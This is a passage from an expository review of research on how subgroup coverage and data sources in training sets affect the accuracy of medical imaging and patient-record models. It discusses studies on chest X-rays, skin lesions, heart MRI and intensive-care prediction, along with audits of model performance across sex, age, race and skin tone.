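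Removing SONIC, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images (44%), raised the model's AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Every lesion in SONIC was benign, and Rolf and colleagues suggest that differences in the rate of malignancy may partly explain the result. For example, if the lighting or camera in SONIC's images is distinctive, a model can learn to treat that appearance as a sign that a lesion is harmless, which doesn't help with images from other clinics. The experiment can't separate this effect from anything else unusual about SONIC.

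### When a group's share matters

These experiments did not show why a group's share of the training data matters in some cases and not in others. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of dividing the same patients into groups. Its medical data were chest X-rays, in which models detected fluid around the lungs, and photographs of skin lesions, which models classified as benign or malignant. The patients were split by sex, age, and technical attributes such as whether the X-ray machine was portable.

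The researchers first trained a model on a random sample of patients. They then trained it further on 11 datasets of equal size, across which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They fitted a straight line to each group's performance against its share of the data. The slope estimates how much a group's performance improves when its share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives the slopes for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, when the further training could change the whole network.

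| Images | How the patients were divided | Gain from 0% to 100% share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Race (white or non-white) | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Age (under or over 60) | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed machine | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | At random | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Age (under or over 50) | 4.9 |
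| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Place on the body | 8.2 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | At random | −1.0 |

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for such differences: that a group gains most if it was scarce in the first round of training, if the model initially performed poorly on it, or if its disease rate is unusual. None held in every dataset. They slightly overstate the case when they call these explanations unreliable, since initial performance was significantly correlated with the effect of a group's share of the training data in the X-rays and in a non-medical dataset of online comments.

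Their explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. Before a network gives a diagnosis, it converts the image into a list of numbers (1,024 in the X-ray model) called a latent representation. The final layer turns this list into a prediction. If sick men and sick women get similar lists, and so do healthy men and healthy women, a final layer trained on men will also work for women, and the share of women in the training data hardly matters. If the lists differ between the sexes, the final layer must be trained on examples from both.

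To measure separation, the researchers compare patients with the same diagnosis, so that a difference in disease rates does not count. They take each of the 1,024 numbers in turn, sort its values into 50 bins and work out what share of each group falls into each bin. The total variation distance between the groups is

TV = ½ × Σ |p_b − q_b|

where p_b and q_b are the two groups' shares in bin b. With only three bins, if one group's shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the other's are 20%, 30% and 50%, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. Identical groups have a distance of 0, and groups that never overlap have a distance of 1. The researchers average the result over all the numbers in the list.

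They also prove a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Take two models that have the same internal representation but final layers trained on different mixes. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each diagnosis, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

When the groups' representations differ by at most ε, any final layer's accuracy in one group is within ε of its overall accuracy. This holds for both final layers, so a group's accuracy can change by at most 2ε more than overall accuracy does. With ε = 0.05 and an overall change of 0.2 percentage points, a group's accuracy can change by at most 10.2 points.

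This guarantee is loose. For the skin images, the limit was above 50 points for every division, including the random one. Under the theorem, a large distance allows a large effect but doesn't imply one. The theorem also requires the distance between whole lists, whereas the measurement compares one number at a time and can miss differences in how the numbers combine.

The case for the hypothesis therefore rests mostly on how well separation predicted the measured effects. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the measure of distance. A correlation of 0.33 would be weak evidence by itself, particularly as each dataset offered only 5 to 11 ways of dividing the cases. The correlations were higher, from 0.60 to 0.95, for two large radiology models already trained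 on more than a million images each. For these models, the researchers used the hypothesis to predict that balancing the data by technical attributes would help most, because those attributes separated the groups most. Doing so raised average accuracy in the groups by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

They also tried to reduce the separation directly by penalising it during training. Separation fell by about 13%, and the effect of a group's share fell from 1.0 percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, a much larger change than the one-point effect the penalty removed. A weaker model might be less sensitive to its training data for some other reason, so this is only preliminary evidence that separation is the cause.

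Another limitation of the main design is that the model had already been trained on a random sample of all the patients, so even a group with a 0% share in the second round had been represented in the first. Training from scratch avoids this problem. It produced the same pattern, with effects on the model's error score up to about ten times as steep as when only the final layer was retrained. The groups were also broad, so a model unaffected by the balance between white and non-white patients may still be affected by the number of patients from one particular ethnic group. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

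### Visible to a network, but not used by it

*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) contains a forerunner of the hypothesis. The paper uses "separability" differently, to mean the AUROC of a separate network trained to predict a patient's group from the image. The researchers used this measure to explain the results of a relabelling experiment like the one in the previous section.

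To examine what the disease models had learned, they also froze each model and retrained only its final layer to predict the patient's group. Models trained on faulty labels had encoded more information about the group when the images revealed it more clearly. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant association. A network can therefore have access to a patient's sex without relying on it much to detect disease.

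Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.986 from the chest X-rays that Alloula and colleagues later used, but only 0.723 from the skin images. Yet the share of each sex in the training data had an effect of 0.4 percentage points for the X-rays and 5.8 points for the skin images. A developer who judged the importance of balance by the 2023 measure, how well sex can be predicted from the images, would have ranked the two datasets in the wrong order. The comparison is rough, because the skin training sets were about a seventh the size of the X-ray sets, and smaller datasets tend to be somewhat more sensitive to their mix.

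The same caution applies to *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.3 million microscope slides from 25 organs. The researchers could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.970 from stomach tissue but only 0.594 from the pancreas. Their map indicates in which organs a diagnostic model could make use of a patient's sex, but they did not test whether such a model needs equal numbers of men and women in its training data.

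### Why another hospital's data can hurt

Researchers who swap patients in a training set have spare cases from the same source. A hospital that wants a better model has usually used all its own records already, so it has to get more patients from a small group elsewhere. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes a trade-off in which extra cases make a model less dependent on chance patterns, but cases from elsewhere make the training data less like the patients the hospital will use the model on.

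They illustrate this with a simple formula. Suppose a hospital has n₁ cases of its own, at distance d₁ from its future patients, and adds cases from another hospital at a larger distance d₂ until it has n in total. If distances combine in proportion to the number of cases, the distance of the whole training set is

(n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

With 1,000 local cases at a distance of 0.05 and 1,000 others at 0.30, the combined distance is 0.175. With 9,000 others it is 0.275, and the local cases have almost no effect on the makeup of the training data. Real distances do not combine as a simple weighted average, and Shen and colleagues prove a more general result about when adding a source increases the distance. A greater distance raises the upper limit on a model's error, but the error may still fall if the extra cases are useful enough.

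In a hypothetical example, one hospital measures lactate, a marker of poor circulation, in every intensive-care patient, while another measures it only in those who already look very ill. At the second hospital, having a lactate result at all is a warning sign. A model trained on both hospitals' records may learn this and overestimate the risk of ordinary patients at the first.

A model trained on combined sources can also learn to use the source itself as a clue. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than at another, anything that identifies the hospital will help predict pneumonia in the combined data. *When More is Less* (2023) added a second dataset to the first and measured accuracy in whichever group the model served worst. Accuracy in that group fell in 43% of cases, even though the added data came from the same site as the test patients. The paper attributes these drops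 to spurious correlations with the hospital. Because accuracy did not fall in most cases, the finding supports testing additional data rather than refusing it.

### Adding 1,000 intensive-care patients

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this question for racial groups. They used records from 12 American hospitals, each with more than 2,000 intensive-care stays. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 local cases and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 cases from another hospital, retrained the model and measured the change in accuracy for each group. For comparison, they also tried adding 1,000 more cases from the original hospital.

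The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the source that helped a group most, the median source and the source that helped least.

| Patients | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

The median gains are smaller than their margins of error, which are 2.6 points for Black patients, 0.9 for white patients and 3.2 for others. Adding data could also help one group and harm another. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for Black and white patients, but almost every addition reduced it for the "other" group. Extra local cases generally helped, though they were usually not the best choice.

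Tan and colleagues then looked for a rule that would identify the helpful sources. Choosing a source that raised a group's share of the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. When they added only that group's patients from the other hospital, adding more of them did not reliably improve accuracy either. Choosing the source whose patients in that group most resembled the local ones, a method adapted from the 2024 paper, also did not help. All three rules worked only with a type of neural network designed for sequences of measurements, and then only for Black patients.

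The test sets were too small to rule out a real benefit, especially where the gap was largest. At one of the hospitals, 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, so a training set of 1,000 would include about 17 Black patients. Adding 1,000 cases from the hospital with the highest proportion of Black patients would raise that number to about 540, and their share of the data from under 2% to 27%. Such an addition ought to help, but a test set of 400 from the first hospital would include only about seven Black patients, so one changed prediction would move the measured accuracy for Black patients by 14 percentage points. Chance also exaggerates the contrast between the best and worst sources. Even if no source had any effect, one of the 12 would score highest and another lowest.

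A second experiment, on predicting deaths in a Boston hospital, treated the hospital's departments as separate data sources. Its results were similarly mixed, and it had the same weakness, with only 17 Black patients among its urgent admissions.

Tan and colleagues found one measure that tracked the changes in accuracy, which they call mean discrepancy. It is the difference between the share of patients for whom a model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. Sources that reduced this discrepancy in a group tended to improve accuracy for that group. This fits the earlier point about disease rates, since a source with very different rates can shift a model's predictions for everybody. But arithmetic guarantees part of the connection. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions must be wrong. To use the measure, a developer also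 has to obtain the new data, retrain the model and test it on labelled local patients, and can then measure accuracy directly.

Recalibrating the models afterwards with 200 held-back cases did not make up for a poor source. It improved the median result for Black and white patients, but in the "other" group the average loss from the worst source grew from 3.4 to 13.0 points.

### Do the results conflict?

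The source of the extra cases explains most of the disagreement. Larrazabal and colleagues varied the proportions of men and women within the same archive. Tan and colleagues changed a group's share by adding patients from another hospital, which also brought in that hospital's measurement practices and death rate. The first kind of change can help even if the second does not reliably do so. SONIC also suggests that the source of the data matters, as does the table of swaps, where the source of a skin image mattered more than the patient's age or sex. A hospital with unusual equipment may therefore have a more serious coverage gap than a demographic count would suggest.

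The results on sex in chest X-rays are harder to reconcile. Larrazabal and colleagues found a significant loss in performance when a sex supplied a quarter of the images, while Alloula and colleagues found almost no effect even when it supplied none. The earlier experiment covered 14 conditions and the later one only fluid around the lungs, and Weng and colleagues found that the effect of the mix varies by disease. The later model was also trained on images from both sexes in its first round of training. I think the effect is real for some diseases and usually modest, but settling the question would require an experiment with the same diseases and training method.

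### What a developer can predict

If a group is absent or nearly absent from the training data, its first cases will probably improve the model more than later ones. In the swapping experiments by Alloula and colleagues, each percentage point of a group's share had, on average, about twice as much effect near 0% and 100% as over the whole range. If a group already supplies a quarter or half of the data and the model still does badly on it, increasing its share is unlikely to help much. The developer should first check the labels, the measurement quality and whether the disease is harder to see in that group.

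A developer with an existing model can use labelled cases to measure how far apart it places the groups, without retraining it. Small samples make the distance look larger than it is, so the right comparison is with random groups of the same size. If a group is no more separate than a random one, adding more of its cases is unlikely to help much, and the money may be better spent on more or better data from all patients. If the group is well separated, extra cases from the same hospital are promising. There is no dependable shortcut for judging cases from another hospital, so the developer has to train the model with and without them and test both versions on enough local patients from the group.

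None of this gives an exact target for the mix. Rolf and colleagues tried to calculate one from a pilot sample, using their formula for how error falls as data are added. They used book reviews, 2,500 from each of two genres, so the conditions were much easier than in a hospital. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

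A more basic problem is that a developer with no cases from a group has nothing to run through the model. The maker of the chest X-ray program tested in Freiburg would have needed X-rays of small children to measure how far they lay from those of adults. With a few hundred, it could instead have run the program on them and counted the false alarms.

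## How tested models perform in poorly covered groups

An audit runs a finished model on labelled patients and measures its accuracy in each group. It tests the model as doctors would use it, but it can't separate the possible causes of a gap between groups. It also doesn't show that anyone was harmed, because missing a cancer in an archived photograph doesn't affect the patient's care. A wrong answer causes harm when a doctor or patient acts on it and would have done better without it, and none of the audits below followed patients to find out whether this happened.

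### Skin lesions

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) tested three models on 440 photographs of skin lesions from 390 patients at Stanford's clinics, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The researchers grouped patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale skin that burns easily) to type VI (very dark skin). Types I–II appeared in 208 images, types III–IV in 25 and types V–VI in 207. As far as possible, the researchers matched each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, so differences in diagnosis should explain little of any performance gap between the two groups.

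The table gives the AUROC for telling malignant lesions from benign ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Common diseases" excludes conditions that affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 people.

| Model | Original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
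| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) | 0.75 | 0.63 |

All three models did far worse than in their original tests, even on light skin. Part of the drop probably comes from the choice of lesions, because doctors biopsy a benign lesion only when it looks suspicious, so the collection lacks easy cases. The gaps between light and dark skin are smaller than this drop, and the confidence intervals overlap.

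Sensitivity gives clearer evidence of a gap. At cut-offs fixed in advance, DeepDerm flagged 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin (about 34 of 49 and 11 of 48). ModelDerm flagged 41% and 12%. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. HAM 10000 classified almost everything as benign and found only 4% of all the cancers, so at that cut-off it was not useful for any skin tone.

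When uncommon diseases were excluded, ModelDerm, which was trained on images of White and Asian patients, had about the same AUROC on light and dark skin. The other two models, trained mostly on images of White patients, still had a gap in AUROC between light and dark skin. ModelDerm still detected a smaller share of common cancers on dark skin (28%) than on light skin (41%), though that difference could be due to chance.

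Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to even out performance between groups. AUROC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50, which they took as evidence that the training data caused the poor performance. This was a weak test of the methods, because the training images had no skin-tone labels and the researchers had to use each image's source instead.

The evidence is better for fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on new cases. The final version of the audit, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), used a larger collection of images (656, according to its preprint), and fine-tuning on them closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the same result more cautiously in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, as a reduction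 in the gap. Either way, a few hundred well-chosen images seem to have narrowed the gap when the three training methods could not, although the improvement on one hospital's photographs may not carry over to another's.

The final audit also found that dermatologists did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Dermatologists often label the images used to train models, so some of their errors may end up in the models. They would also diagnose these patients if no model were available, so a gap in a model's performance between light and dark skin is not by itself a reason to prefer the dermatologist.

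### Newer models on skin images

Most later tests also find lower performance on darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, reports a pooled AUROC of about 0.88, with accuracy tending to be higher on types I–III than on types IV–VI. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, tested OpenAI's general-purpose model on 324 biopsy-confirmed images and found significantly lower sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for melanoma on types III–VI than on types I–II. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), a dermatologist rated the answers of SkinGPT-4, a dermatology language model. Its diagnostic accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between the lightest and darkest skin.

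By contrast, *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) found that the model did no worse on darker skin and, if anything, did better. The researchers chose 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone groups and asked GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and has since superseded, whether each lesion was malignant. From magnified images alone, it flagged 79% of the malignant lesions in the darkest group and 48% in the lightest.

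Frederickson and colleagues also report no statistically significant differences between the groups, which is hard to reconcile with their own table. The model was right about 61 of 92 lesions in the second-darkest group and 38 of 92 in the second-lightest. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand, according to a standard comparison of two proportions. Frederickson and colleagues compared F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, but those also differed widely (0.72 against 0.40).

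Overall, GPT-5.2 classified 56% of the lesions correctly. Half of the lesions were malignant, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Close-up photographs raised accuracy only to about 61%. The model did no worse on dark skin, but that does not justify using such a weak model on anyone, and Frederickson and colleagues do not suggest that it does.

Tests in real clinics rarely include enough patients with dark skin to measure a performance gap. Pham and colleagues describe PROVE-AI, a prospective study of 435 people with 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas. The algorithm detected 96.8% of the melanomas but wrongly flagged about six in ten of the other lesions. Dermatologists distinguished melanomas from other lesions better after seeing its scores. The study comes closer to showing benefit than any test on archived images, but 96% of participants were White, and only about 17 people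 belonged to all other groups combined.

The Fitzpatrick scale adds uncertainty to these results. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, notes that Fitzpatrick designed the scale for a purpose other than measuring skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether two raters would assign the same patient to the same type. Studies also divide "light" from "dark" at different points on the scale, so the sizes of their performance gaps are not comparable.

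### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups, meaning they more often classified sick patients in these groups as healthy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes the pattern in this literature as systematic underdiagnosis of Black patients, which could put them in the wrong place in a queue and delay their treatment. This harm is plausible, but these were research models run on archived images, so they did not delay any patient's treatment.

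Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that faulty labels or different disease rates could also produce this pattern. For example, suppose a model makes no mistakes, but 5% of the patients labelled sick in group A and 15% of those labelled sick in group B are really healthy. The model will seem to miss 5% of the disease in group A and 15% in group B, and an auditor will report a gap of 10 percentage points that is due entirely to the labels.

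The labels are poor enough to make this a serious possibility. Much of this research uses two American archives, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, whose labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each archive. The radiologists agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels overall and 15% to 45% for pneumonia, depending on the archive and the radiologist. The sample contained equal numbers from six categories, so these figures are not error rates for whole archives. More importantly, the check did not compare patient groups. Errors spread evenly across groups would not create a false gap between them, so the cause of the 2021 result is still unknown. Finding it would take a test set that radiologists have labelled from the images themselves,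 with enough sick patients in each group.

### Chest X-rays by age and sex

Rafferty and Rajan also trained the same type of network separately on three archives and tested each model on patients from its own archive who were held back from training. CheXpert comes from Stanford, the NIH archive from Maryland and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. The table gives each group's average AUROC over six labels, such as pneumonia and "no finding", with the group's share of the archive in brackets.

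| Patients | CheXpert | NIH archive | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.798 (34%) | 0.901 (45%) | 0.913 (53%) |
| Men | 0.853 (66%) | 0.933 (55%) | 0.958 (47%) |
| Under 40 | 0.597 (19%) | 0.851 (32%) | 0.682 (6%) |
| 40 to 64 | 0.883 (49%) | 0.938 (56%) | 0.966 (31%) |
| 65 and over | 0.746 (32%) | 0.612 (12%) | 0.824 (63%) |

The smallest age group had the lowest AUROC in every archive, which supports Rafferty and Rajan's conclusion that performance closely follows the make-up of the data. But the conclusion is wrong for the best-covered groups. Patients aged 65 and over made up nearly two thirds of PadChest, but the model ranked them much less accurately than middle-aged patients, who made up less than a third. Women were a slight majority in PadChest and still had a lower score than men.

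The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and some of them must be very uncertain. The selected PadChest images included 48 cases of collapsed lung. A test set with one tenth of the images would contain about five of these cases, spread over three age groups, yet collapsed lung counts for a sixth of each group's average.

Moving a model to another hospital changed its performance by more than most of the demographic gaps. The model trained on PadChest had an AUROC of 0.944 on PadChest images and 0.646 on CheXpert images, a drop of 0.30, compared with a gap of 0.045 between men and women in PadChest. Another network identified which archive an X-ray came from almost without error, so the images must differ in ways unrelated to disease.

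### Vision-language models

Vision-language foundation models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without a separate label for each disease. They can then look for conditions they weren't specifically trained to detect, and some match radiologists on standard tests. Training on reports avoids the software used to label the archives, but the reports still come from the same hospitals and patients.

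Audits have found gaps in these models too. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that some of the gaps are larger for groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women, so an audit by race or sex alone can understate them.

### Heart scans by sex and race

Some models measure anatomy instead of diagnosing disease. *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that outlines the heart's chambers on MRI scans. Software uses the outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of a chamber's blood pumped out with each beat. The scans came from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The researchers excluded people with known heart disease, trained the model on 4,410 people and tested it on 1,250.

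They scored each outline against one drawn by an expert, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × area in both outlines ÷ (area of the model's outline + area of the expert's outline)

If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 90, Dice is 90%.

| Group | People in training data | People in test data | Average Dice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,570 | 1,025 | 92.39 |
| Asian | 313 | 83 | 88.29 |
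| Black | 190 | 47 | 86.02 |
| Other | 144 | 34 | 85.96 |
| Mixed | 136 | 34 | 84.49 |
| Chinese | 87 | 27 | 83.77 |

Dice scores for racial groups fall in the same order as the number of people from each group in the training data. Men and women, who appeared in nearly equal numbers, had almost identical scores (91.35% and 91.32%). The racial gaps remained after Puyol-Antón and colleagues adjusted for age, body size, blood pressure, heart size and other factors. In their earlier work, a model trained on a much smaller but racially balanced set had a smaller racial gap and was less accurate overall.

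This is about as strong as an audit's evidence gets that coverage affects performance, but the outlines may also have played a part. Two laboratories drew them for 4,975 of the hearts and a third team drew the other 685, and their source also affected the scores. The researchers did not check whether experts agree with each other equally well for every race.

A lower Dice score matters only if it changes a measurement that doctors use. The average error in left ventricular ejection fraction was 2.1 percentage points for White participants and between 3.3 and 4.7 for the other groups. However, the relative error in left ventricular mass was smaller for Black participants (7.3%) than for White participants (8.4%).

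Puyol-Antón and colleagues then trained a second model on data that also included 200 people with diseased heart muscle, and tested it on 150 others. Doctors sort heart failure into three categories by ejection fraction, partly to choose treatment. For the category with the weakest pumping, the model misclassified about 4 of the 107 White patients (3.7%) and 10 of the 43 other patients (23.3%). For the middle category, the rates were much closer, at 5.6% and 9.3%. Some of these errors could lead to the wrong drugs if a doctor relied on the model alone, though no doctor did so in this study. The 43 patients are also too few to say much about any one group.

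### Deaths, transplants and emergencies

The pattern is less consistent in models that use patient records. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined three models that combine notes with measurements and other data. One predicts deaths in an American intensive care unit, one predicts the failure of transplanted kidneys at a German centre, and one sorts German ambulance patients by urgency.

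They report AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is another name for sensitivity. AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when an outcome is rare, because it falls when false alarms outnumber correct ones. Random scoring gives an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate, so a group with a lower death rate tends to have a lower AUPRC even if the model works equally well for it.

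| Group | Share of training data | Deaths in test data | AUROC | AUPRC | 95% interval for AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 253 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Black | 9% | 24 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Hispanic | 3% | 8 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.43–0.99 |
| Asian | 2% | 9 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.26–0.94 |

The model scored much higher for Hispanic patients than for Black patients, although Hispanic patients made up only a third as much of the training data. The score for Hispanic patients is based on eight deaths, so it could easily be luck. Roller and colleagues found a significant difference only between White and Black patients. A slightly lower death rate among Black patients in the test data (9% against 11%) may explain a little of that difference. The AUPRC was lower still for Black women, at 0.36.

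The transplant model performed better for men, who made up 61% of the training patients, than for women (AUPRC 0.61 against 0.49). But it also performed better for patients with a kidney from a living donor, who made up about a third of the training data, than for those whose donor had died (0.70 against 0.53). Roller and colleagues suggest medical reasons for some of the gaps. The usual blood test for kidney function is less reliable in frail people with little muscle, which may explain why the model did worse for patients over 75.

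The ambulance model recognised 86% of the patients in the most urgent category, but only about 14 of the 18 children in it (78%). A manual check found that about 30% of the triage labels were wrong, so some of those 18 children may not have needed immediate care, and others labelled less urgent may have.

### Models already in clinical use

These audits compare groups of patients with one another. For someone deciding whether to accept a coverage gap, the comparison with ordinary care may matter more. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in a well-covered group and 80% in a poorly covered one. Using the model in place of the second group's doctors would mean fewer wrong diagnoses if those doctors are right 70% of the time, but more if they are right 85% of the time.

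Chen and colleagues' review of models in clinical use makes this comparison across 171 studies with 209,772 patients. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Patients | Model | Clinicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | < 0.001 |
| Same country or city as the model's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | < 0.001 |
| Different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
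| White and Asian | 82.0% | 78.1% | < 0.001 |
| Black and multiracial | 79.7% | 79.2% | 0.93 |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | < 0.001 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

The models beat the clinicians by about four to six percentage points in the well-covered groups. In the disadvantaged groups they lost that advantage but were not significantly worse than the clinicians. Chen and colleagues argue that a model as good as a competent clinician is still valuable where specialists are scarce, and that hospitals should adapt and test such models locally instead of waiting for one that works equally well everywhere. If the models really match clinicians in these groups, this is a strong argument for tolerating a gap.

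The data do not establish that the models match clinicians in lower-middle-income countries. "Not significantly worse" can mean that the two perform equally or that a study is too small to detect a difference. About eight of the studies came from these countries. If all eight compared the model with clinicians, a P value of 0.48 is compatible with the model being anywhere from about 23 percentage points worse to about 12 points better. To show that a model is no worse than clinicians, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a loss in performance would be acceptable, then include enough patients to rule out a larger one.

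Chen and colleagues also caution that clinicians in poor regions may be overworked and badly equipped, which would make matching them a low standard. The concern is fair in general, but it does not fit their figures, since clinicians in lower-middle-income countries had the highest accuracy in the table. Selective publication or easier cases might explain that result. The racial comparison is also rough, because the reviewers inferred race from the country when a study did not report it. Average accuracy also weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

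### How often poor coverage and poor performance coincide

The table covers the five audits that allow a simple count. It compares each smaller group in the training data with the largest group of the same kind, such as each minority with White patients. It uses AUROC for skin lesions and chest X-rays, Dice for heart scans and AUPRC for patient records. It leaves out the near-tie between men and women in the heart scans.

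| Audit | Comparisons | Smaller group did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (Daneshjou and colleagues) | 3 | 3 |
| Chest X-rays (Rafferty and Rajan) | 9 | 7 |
| Heart scans (Puyol-Antón and colleagues) | 5 | 5 |
| Deaths in intensive care (Roller and colleagues) | 5 | 3 |
| Kidney transplants (Roller and colleagues) | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 19 |

The smaller group did worse in 19 of the 24 comparisons, compared with an expected 12 or so if coverage had nothing to do with performance. This suggests that scarcity in the training data is a useful warning sign, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparisons overlap. For example, the three skin models were tested on the same photographs, and all the heart comparisons share one group of White participants. Researchers may also be more inclined to publish an audit that finds a gap. On the measures used here, they reported a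 statistically significant difference for only six of the 19: the five heart comparisons and the one between Black and White patients in intensive care.

The five exceptions are men and middle-aged patients in PadChest, recipients of kidneys from living donors, and two groups in intensive care, Hispanic patients and those recorded as "other". Small numbers may explain the Hispanic result. Chance is a less likely explanation for the middle-aged result, since AUROC was highest for middle-aged patients in all three X-ray archives, whether they made up 31% of the patients or 56%. Their X-rays may be easier to read than those of older people, who often have several conditions at once. Transplants from living donors also tend to turn out better, which may make the failures easier to detect. The difficulty of a group's cases can therefore affect a model's performance more than the group's share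 of the data does.

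## Finding the gaps before a model is used

A developer must identify poorly covered patients before it can keep a model from being used on them, and the case for partial coverage assumes that this is possible before release. Developers usually define the intended-use population, choose groups within it for whom the model might perform differently, count the patients and outcome events in each group, and estimate performance with a margin of error. This finds some gaps easily, but many groups are too small to test, and hospital records often don't show who belongs to them.

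### Choosing and counting groups

A hypothetical model warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and is intended for all hospital inpatients. Its developer can list the groups this includes, such as newborns, women who have just given birth and people on dialysis. The list could go on indefinitely, so each group needs a reason to be on it, such as showing different signs of disease from other patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a study of how audits fail, give newborns as the clearest example for sepsis, because their normal vital signs differ sharply from those of adults, on whom developers mostly train such models.

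The developer also has to choose what to measure, and Roy and colleagues argue that this choice should depend on what doctors will do with the prediction. For a sepsis warning, they would compare the share of cases missed in each group at a fixed alarm rate, because each extra hour before effective treatment for septic shock is associated with roughly 7.6% lower survival.

The groups a model serves poorly need not be demographic. Weng and colleagues could not fully explain why some chest X-ray models performed differently on men and women. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes later work that traced such a gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which appeared in different proportions of men's and women's X-rays and which the model used as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally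 well on both sexes. Doctors insert drains to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on them may miss the condition in untreated patients. An audit by sex would reveal a gap but misidentify which patients are at risk.

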